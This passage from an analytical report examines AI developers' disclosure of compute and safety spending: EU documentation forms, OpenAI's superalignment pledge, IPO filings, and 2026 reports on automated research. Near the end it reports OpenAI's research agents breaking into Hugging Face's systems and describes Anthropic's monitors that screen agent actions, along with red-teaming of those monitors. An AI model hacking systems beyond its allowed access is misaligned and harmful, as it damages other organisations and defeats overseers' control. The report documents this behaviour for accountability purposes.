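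A company that refuses to sign still needs the same facts on file, so the code mostly adds a common layout and a required level of precision. For signatories, the European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

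Some developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and that every developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A freely licensed model with V3's training compute, which is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, could qualify. A developer that has already published its figures may therefore have to give the regulator less documentation than one that has kept them private.

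### Who receives the compute figures

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has a column of tick-boxes for each of three types of recipient, but none for the public. The recipients are the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, and downstream companies, which build products on the model.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
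|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| How the company measured compute | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| How the company measured energy | Description | Description | Nothing |
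| Compute for running the model on a test task | FLOP, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |

Companies should give downstream firms their information unprompted. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only after the AI Office requests it. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only the entries strictly necessary for the task. Companies usually have 14 days to reply, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Officials must protect confidential information and trade secrets, so OpenAI could have given the AI Office every figure it withheld from the GPT-4 report without revealing any of them to competitors.

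A company can enter "N/A" for energy if its cloud or chip supplier has not provided the necessary information, but the company should say what is missing. There is no such option for compute. Developers could hardly claim not to know the figure, because they must notify the Commission if a model passes 10^25 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues note.

Until the Commission adopts binding rules on measurement, each company describes its own method. This description matters because two companies could count different work and still report to the same precision. The second significant figure may also mean little, because with the 30 per cent margin in the Commission's guidelines, the form's example of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP could represent anything from 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25.

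### What the form would show for DeepSeek-V3

From the figures DeepSeek published, its entries for the AI Office would be roughly:

- 6 × 10^1 days of training
- 1 × 10^5 H800 chip-days
- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 6.7 × 10^11 parameters
- 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens

A national authority would see only "1–3 months" and 10^24 FLOP, along with ranges or rounded figures for the model and its data.

The AI Office could check the compute total against the chip-days. At 33 to 50 per cent utilisation, 10^5 chip-days come to 2.8 to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which fits the declared figure. The check against the model's size could go wrong, because it needs the number of active parameters and the form only has an entry for total parameters. DeepSeek would have to give the active number in one of the descriptive entries. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts designs like V3, so a separate entry for active parameters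 would be an easy improvement.

### Cost and priorities

The form has no entry for the cost of a model, the number of staff, the research budget or how a company divides its compute. The entry on running the model covers the compute for a test task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, not the total compute the company uses to serve customers. Companies also explain their main design choices in about 200 words. A company might write that it chose a small model because small models are cheap to run, but it would not have to give any spending figures.

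The code's safety and security chapter, which is relevant only to the most advanced models, comes closer to addressing companies' priorities. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Measure 8.2 requires companies to give the people responsible for managing risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing resources. The measure sets no minimum amount or share. Companies must describe in their safety frameworks who holds these responsibilities, so the AI Office could learn who is in charge of a risk without learning what budget they have.

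Measure 8.2 is more specific than the Seoul promises of "sufficient resources" because it names compute and money separately and the AI Office can ask about them. It is unclear whether the office will ask for amounts. The Commission's study discusses the measure only briefly because it found a greater need to clarify the rules on who is responsible for what.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code. The best-known model developers among them were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer.

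Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies on the list on 1 August 2025, and the European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. The list has since become shorter. By September, eight small organisations, such as Accexible and Lawise, had disappeared and only AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's list does not include the reasons they left.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would be damaging to innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI has also fought disclosure in the United States. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, describe its lawsuit against a California law that requires a general description of training data. xAI argues that the law violates its right to free speech and its intellectual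 property, and it appealed after a trial court declined to block enforcement.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code on 18 July 2025, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. It said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Other companies had similar complaints but signed anyway. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had called the code unworkable, and that Mistral had joined more than 45 companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act. Google and Mistral may have signed because they would have to comply with the Act either way.

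No Chinese developer is on the list. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu AI are all absent, although Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments. These companies still have to follow the Act if they place their models on the EU market.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The documentation duties applied for a year before the Commission could penalise breaches. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand technical documentation, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) puts the maximum fine for inadequate safety measures at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

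The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

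In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said that the recipients of the requests included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung). A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

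None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute or energy. The AI Office may have asked one privately, but its known priorities so far are copyright and security, which makes sense after a year in which models broke into other organisations' systems. As a result, nobody outside the Commission knows whether companies' compute entries are complete or accurate.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute use and test results. The signatories noted that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. The AI Office has at least opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report a false figure even if it looked consistent on paper.

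### How companies filled in the compulsory summary

The public summary of training data is a useful guide to what companies do with an official template, because it is compulsory and anyone can read it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page template in which developers give general information about the model, list its data sources and explain how they processed the data.

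At first, most large developers did not publish a summary of their training data. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without a meaningful summary. An extensive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that small teams of open-source developers had published summaries, while OpenAI, Google and xAI still had not.

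The number of public summaries rose sharply around the date when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes the situation in August. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries, up from five in January. Some of the increase comes from new models and more searching, but the timing suggests that companies responded more to the threat of fines than to the duty to publish.

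The lab, which is based at Trinity College Dublin, grades each summary from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Of the 80 summaries, it had graded 64 by December:

| Developer and model | Signed the transparency chapter | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | Yes | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | No | A | A+ |
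| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | No | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | No | C | D+ |
| ByteDance, Seed 2.0 Pro | No | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | No | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | Yes | D | F |

Signing the code is a poor predictor of these grades. Meta's summary scored the same as Anthropic's, and xAI's scored slightly higher even though xAI is fighting a similar requirement in California. Small developers with open models did much better than large companies. DeepSeek scored poorly on data, although it had published a lot about V3's compute.

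The lab also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it found none. IBM and Writer, the only companies to earn every compute point in the 2025 transparency index, both have models on this list. All 46 models come from signatories of the code, which probably reflects where the lab looked, since it calls its analysis preliminary. The list therefore doesn't show that every Chinese developer has complied. Alibaba, for example, appears neither among the published summaries nor among the missing ones.

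Some of the missing summaries may exist. The lab had trouble finding those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, and eventually found OpenAI's through a general help page about the AI Act. Maynard, who made his own collection of summaries, points out that there is no central register.

If companies published the documentation form as well, they would probably treat its descriptive entries in the same way. The compute entry leaves less room for vagueness because it requires a number to a stated precision.

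### Published forms

No signatory appears to have published a completed documentation form. The closest example is from the Swiss AI Initiative, a non-signatory whose Apertus model is fully open. Tutorial of Life (2026), a blog, says the Apertus model card links to an "EU Code of Practice document".

EPFL's *Apertus* lists the code, datasets and intermediate versions released with the model, which the Swiss university helped to develop. With that much material public, a completed form would reveal little new information.

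Signatories do not disclose more about compute elsewhere either. *MÖVE* (2026), a comparison of 39 language models for the German public sector, scored how much developers disclose about each one. Signatories' models averaged 5.6 per cent on compute and energy, while other models averaged 16.7 per cent, probably because the latter group included more open-weight models, whose developers tend to publish more technical detail. Signatories scored higher on information about how to use a model, where Wan and colleagues also found most of the signatories' advantage.

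A follow-up, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), found that compute and energy was the least transparent subject it examined. Developers disclosed no training energy figure for 84.6 per cent of the models. A signatory could score zero here and still comply fully with the code by keeping the figure on file until the AI Office asks for it.

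## Spending: OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, outside estimates and stock-market filings

A company can complete the EU form and the OECD questionnaire without revealing what share of its resources goes to safety. OpenAI volunteered a figure in July 2023, when it promised 20 per cent of its compute to a single safety problem. Less than a year later, people familiar with the work said OpenAI had never provided the promised compute.

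### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it. OpenAI worded its pledge in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it gives the amount as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

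Others soon reworded the pledge. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20 per cent of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes future purchases.

OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured, or whether "secured" covered only chips already running or also capacity booked for later years. It also did not say how it would spread the 20 per cent over the four years.

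The pledge was also vague about which work qualified. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected "many teams to contribute", including those that scale new methods up to deployment, so it could have counted some product training toward the pledge. The pledged work was supposed to be in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. No one outside the company was responsible for checking any of this.

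### How the base changes the promise

A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute a year when it makes its pledge, and its compute then triples every year. Tripling is realistic, because Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples each year. The company would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years, or 4,000 in total.

| What the company means by 20 per cent | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of the 4,000 units |
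|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first 100 units, spread over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the starting level, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of whatever it has each year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the pledge is forty times as large as the least generous. The phrase "to date" fits the first two rows, and would fit the third only if OpenAI had already booked the later growth. Someone who read "20 per cent of compute" in a headline probably assumed the reading in the third row.

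A fixed base isn't dishonest in itself, since a company can be more confident of delivering compute it already has. But the share going to safety work then shrinks as the company grows. In the first row, it falls from 5 per cent in the first year to less than 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

OpenAI could have removed much of the doubt about its pledge by publishing the total computing power from which the 20 per cent would be taken. It has since disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips. A fifth of that would equal about 340,000 chips, and the people due to receive it could compare that figure with what they got.

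### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who said in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down this team's requests.

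One of the sources said OpenAI had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. These are close to the readings in the table, and the team itself could not tell which one applied.

Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other work. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, said the company needed to keep improving its safety work, and set out an approach that relied more on testing models under development. Kahn's account of the reply includes nothing about the 20 per cent pledge.

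The sources were anonymous, and a team that wants more chips is not neutral about its own budget. They also disagreed about when the problem began. Most said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike complained about compute under his own name.

It is harder to establish that OpenAI broke its promise than that it neglected the team. The pledge covers four years, ending in July 2027, so if OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it could not yet have missed its target in May 2024. It could also point to work by other teams. The wording of the pledge allows both defences, though neither is very convincing now that OpenAI has disbanded the team it called its chief bet.

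### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published three months after OpenAI's pledge, Bengio and other prominent researchers called on big technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into safety and ethical use.

This request has a clearer base than OpenAI's promise. A research and development budget covers wages as well as chips, and companies set a new one regularly, so the amount for safety would grow with the company. Bengio and colleagues also wanted to fund a wider range of work: making models controllable, testing them for dangerous abilities, and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence operations.

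They described spending a third on safety as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable. The comparison is loose, because a company could meet the target and still spend twice as much on capability as on safety.

Companies would also have to decide what counts as safety work. As with Casper and colleagues' exemption for such work, a company could meet much of the target by relabelling as safety any training that also makes its models more useful. A useful report would give the total research budget, the amount spent on safety and a list of the work included, so that readers could subtract any item they didn't consider safety.

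No scheme described so far collects those figures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closest with its question about compute allocation, but that question leaves out wages and covers only one model.

### Counting people

After OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to give staff numbers, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai made its own count for a 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, which Mint also published. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at the four companies. They had more than 11,000 employees between them, so the share was at most 3.4 per cent.

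Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It defined safety broadly, including security and preventing chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also counted people on temporary safety fellowships and outsiders who look for flaws in return for rewards, which would raise the number. But many researchers at these companies have titles such as "member of technical staff" that don't show what they do, and Glass.ai probably missed some of them.

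OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none supplied an alternative figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an engineer who spends half her time on safeguards is hard to classify. But the undercount would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion. Even if only half of the 11,000 employees worked in research, a third of that group would be more than 1,800 people, about five times Glass.ai's count.

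Staff numbers are also an imperfect guide to spending. Compute is these companies' largest expense, and a small team with many chips can cost more than a large team with few.

### Counting publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead uses what the companies publish. Its author collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. An AI model, Gemini, read only the titles and estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then fitted a curve to show how the share of each company's publications that was about safety had changed.

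The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. The author was surprised, but suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams were saying more publicly.

Unpublished work makes all three trends hard to interpret. Companies rarely publish research that would help a rival build a better frontier model, but they have less reason to hide safety research. A company that stopped publishing its capability research would therefore appear to have become more devoted to safety. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share.

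The count also depends on which websites are included. Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the author seems to have missed. The author also pointed out that a paper in DeepMind's index and a post on a company's front page each count as one item, although they are very different.

The result measures what companies choose to show. It might be useful for noticing that a company has stopped publishing safety research, but it can't reveal how the company divides its budget.

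### How OpenAI divided its compute spending

Epoch AI came closer to a budget by using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. According to these reports, OpenAI would spend $3 billion that year on compute for training and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). A further $1 billion was for research compute, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years".

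Epoch AI assumed that "multiple" meant two, so that the full research cost was $2 billion. Three years would make it $3 billion. Since nobody outside OpenAI knew where the company drew the line between training and research, Epoch AI added the two together:

$3 billion + $2 billion = $5 billion for research and development

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the models OpenAI released from early 2024 to early 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values give a cost of about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion, so even a careful estimate is very uncertain. Its central estimate for all the final runs was roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the $5 billion.

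The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The cost of a final training run, such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million, is a poor guide to what a company spends on development.

The investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, so the totals may be somewhat off. They also left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

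A fifth of the $6.8 billion spent on inference and research is nearly $1.4 billion, which gives a rough price for the 20 per cent pledge. It is hard to imagine OpenAI giving that much in one year to a team of 25, which is another reason to doubt that it intended the most generous reading. The one-third demand would have come to about $1.7 billion for compute alone. Epoch AI's breakdown does not show how much OpenAI spent on safety, because it divides compute by activity and does not separate safety researchers' experiments from everyone else's.

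### What the Hong Kong prospectuses added

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing its business and finances. Going public is voluntary, but a company that does so can't leave out its costs just because they are embarrassing. An auditor checks the annual accounts, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. The OECD's questionnaire and the transparency index have no comparable safeguards.

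Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. From their prospectuses, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, obtained something that no frontier developer had published, the amount a company spends on compute for research and development:

| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Estimated share for final training runs |
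|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion (estimate from press reports) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (prospectus) | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (prospectus) | 12.3% |

Zhipu AI's figure covers only computing services it bought from others. The company also owns and leases some equipment, but its prospectus does not give the cost of using this equipment for research.

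The last column is still an outside estimate, because neither company had to state what each model cost. Denain and Wu turned the hardware formula around to convert operations into money:

cost = FLOP / (H · U · 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

H is again the chip's peak speed and U its utilisation. The article assumes 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for ordinary training and a cost of $1.50 to $3 an hour. For reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, it gives two utilisation ranges, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

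MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute is uncertain and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, close to the other two. Denain and Wu had wondered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Zhipu AI's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

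The broader finding is better supported. At all three companies, research and development compute cost roughly four to ten times as much as the final training runs. IBM's own breakdown for one Granite model is in the same range, with the final pre-training run accounting for a fifth of the cost.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic was the first large frontier developer to publish a prospectus of its own. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the US securities regulator. Journalists saw a version in September. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

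Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 alone it spent $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides that sum as follows:

- $2.38 billion at most for serving paying customers
- $640 million at most for free access to Claude (an estimate)
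- $5.93 billion at least for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude (the remainder)

About two-thirds of the spending therefore went on developing models and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The two small Chinese companies disclosed more about this, since they stated their research compute directly.

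The filing also allows a rare check on an outside estimate. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025. The total, $6.8 billion, was about 7 per cent below the figure Anthropic later published. Epoch AI's estimate of all expenses, $9.7 billion, was about 23 per cent too low, perhaps partly because it left out depreciation. Estimates based on good press reports can evidently be close for compute, but they depend on someone leaking the numbers.

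The number of operations remains very uncertain even when the sum in dollars is known. If all of the $5.93 billion had been spent on H100-type chips, Denain and Wu's ranges for price and ordinary training utilisation would give between 1.1 and 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic uses four kinds of chip from different suppliers and does not publish the proportions, so the true range is wider. The calculation also cannot show how much compute any single model used. Investors want to know whether a company can pay its bills, and a FLOP total does little to help them judge that.

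The October version of Anthropic's prospectus left blank the total that the company had committed to spend on future computing, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* noted. Journalists added up the individual contracts and got as much as $807 billion. A week later, Anthropic filed an amended version that gave the total as about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion was due within a year (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion, apparently from a later update. A voluntary scheme could not have required Anthropic to disclose the total.

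The reported figures do not separate safety research from other research, but the filing does discuss priorities in its text. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It also listed 88 risks, starting with the risk that its models may behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

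A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of a company's priorities than a warning in a prospectus, where companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. Writing for people who are about to buy shares would plausibly have that effect.

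Anthropic now has to publish accounts every quarter. Epoch AI estimates from the third-quarter results that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in those three months, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic must keep reporting its costs, though it may be able to stop reporting compute as a separate total.

### What is public about OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By early December it had not published a prospectus. Ryan, in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*, reported in November that the company was preparing to list in 2027. In the remarks she quotes, however, Brockman gives no year and says only that OpenAI wants to go public when the time is right.

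Some of OpenAI's accounts are public anyway, because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited results for 2025, which the *Financial Times* verified. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

OpenAI's compute budget has grown far beyond the amount on which it based its 2023 pledge. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A fifth of the 2026 amount would be $10 billion, more than Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024.

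## Company reports in 2026 on automated research and the use of compute

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on 17 September 2026. It reports that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety research. It also covers how much of the research Anthropic's Claude models do and how the company oversees its AI agents. Anthropic's prospectus, issued more than five weeks later, gave investors the cost of its compute but not the share used for safety research. OpenAI had published its own report on automated research eleven days before Anthropic's report. With no outside questionnaire to follow, each company chose its own measures, and the two sets of figures hardly overlap.

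In June, Anthropic explained why it publishes this kind of information. Its *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic rated its research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

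- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the research in February and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the research was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

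The 26 per cent figure depends heavily on where the raters draw the line between the two middle levels. About 64 per cent of the work was rated AL3, and if the raters had moved a tenth of that AL3 work up a level, Claude's share would have been 32 per cent. A model that rates its own family's work may also be biased in either direction. If Anthropic used the same method throughout, the rise from 1 per cent in February is more convincing than the 26 per cent figure itself, because a modest bias could not explain so large an increase.

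Even an accurate figure for the share of research work Claude leads would not show how much faster the research was going. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and hardly speed up the research if it still had to wait for people to finish the rest.

### What the 6 per cent is a share of

Anthropic measured its compute allocation from 13 to 20 July. It reported that safety work used 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, a total that excludes compute used to serve customers. It also reported that safety work used about 12 per cent of the compute for research done by AI.

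Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and Scripps News blurred this by describing the figures as 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources, devoted to "safety monitoring". Mint and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* refer to safety work, a broader category. The two numbers are not the ends of a range, because 12 per cent applies to AI-driven research and 6 per cent to all research. The share for the rest must therefore be below 6 per cent. If AI-driven research used a quarter of the research compute, for example, safety would have received 4 per cent of the remainder.

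The prospectus allows a rough estimate of safety's share of Anthropic's total compute spending. The company spent at least $5.93 billion on development and internal use in the first half of 2026. At 6 per cent of that, safety spending would be about $360 million, or 4 per cent of total compute spending for the period. The estimate is rough because some of the company's own use of Claude is not research and the July week may not have been typical.

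According to Reuters, Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when the compute advanced safety and capability equally. This choice lowered the reported safety share. But even if counting that compute as safety work doubled the share to 12 per cent, it would be well below the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for, and below the fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised in 2023.

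### Thirty thousand agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

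These numbers measure how much the monitors cover, but not how well they work. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. To find out which, someone has to misbehave on purpose and count how often the monitor detects it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has done work of this kind at Anthropic. Its *Featured Research* lists a red-teaming exercise on the company's internal agent monitoring from March 2026, five months before the figures above.

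### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI states this priority clearly and gives a date, but does not say how much of its compute or staff it has assigned to it.

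In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time. Four agents running side by side for eight hours count as four agent-workdays, whatever they produce. The ratio measures running time, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 26 per cent, which is a share of the work.

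The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 a year. Like DeepSeek's $2 per GPU-hour, these figures are based on market prices, not what the company paid.

The report's less impressive figures are more informative about whether AI can do research alone. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI warns that its available compute had grown significantly too, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents.

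### What OpenAI disclosed about its compute

OpenAI published some compute data because of a security failure. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it further restricted its newest model, Astra, because of the model's possible hacking abilities.

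Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. With A for Astra's allocation before the change and B for everything else in the data:

0.172 · B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 · A, so B ≈ 2.9 · A

Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of this compute, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Outsiders cannot work out how many chips that was, because OpenAI gives only relative figures, as it did for GPT-4.

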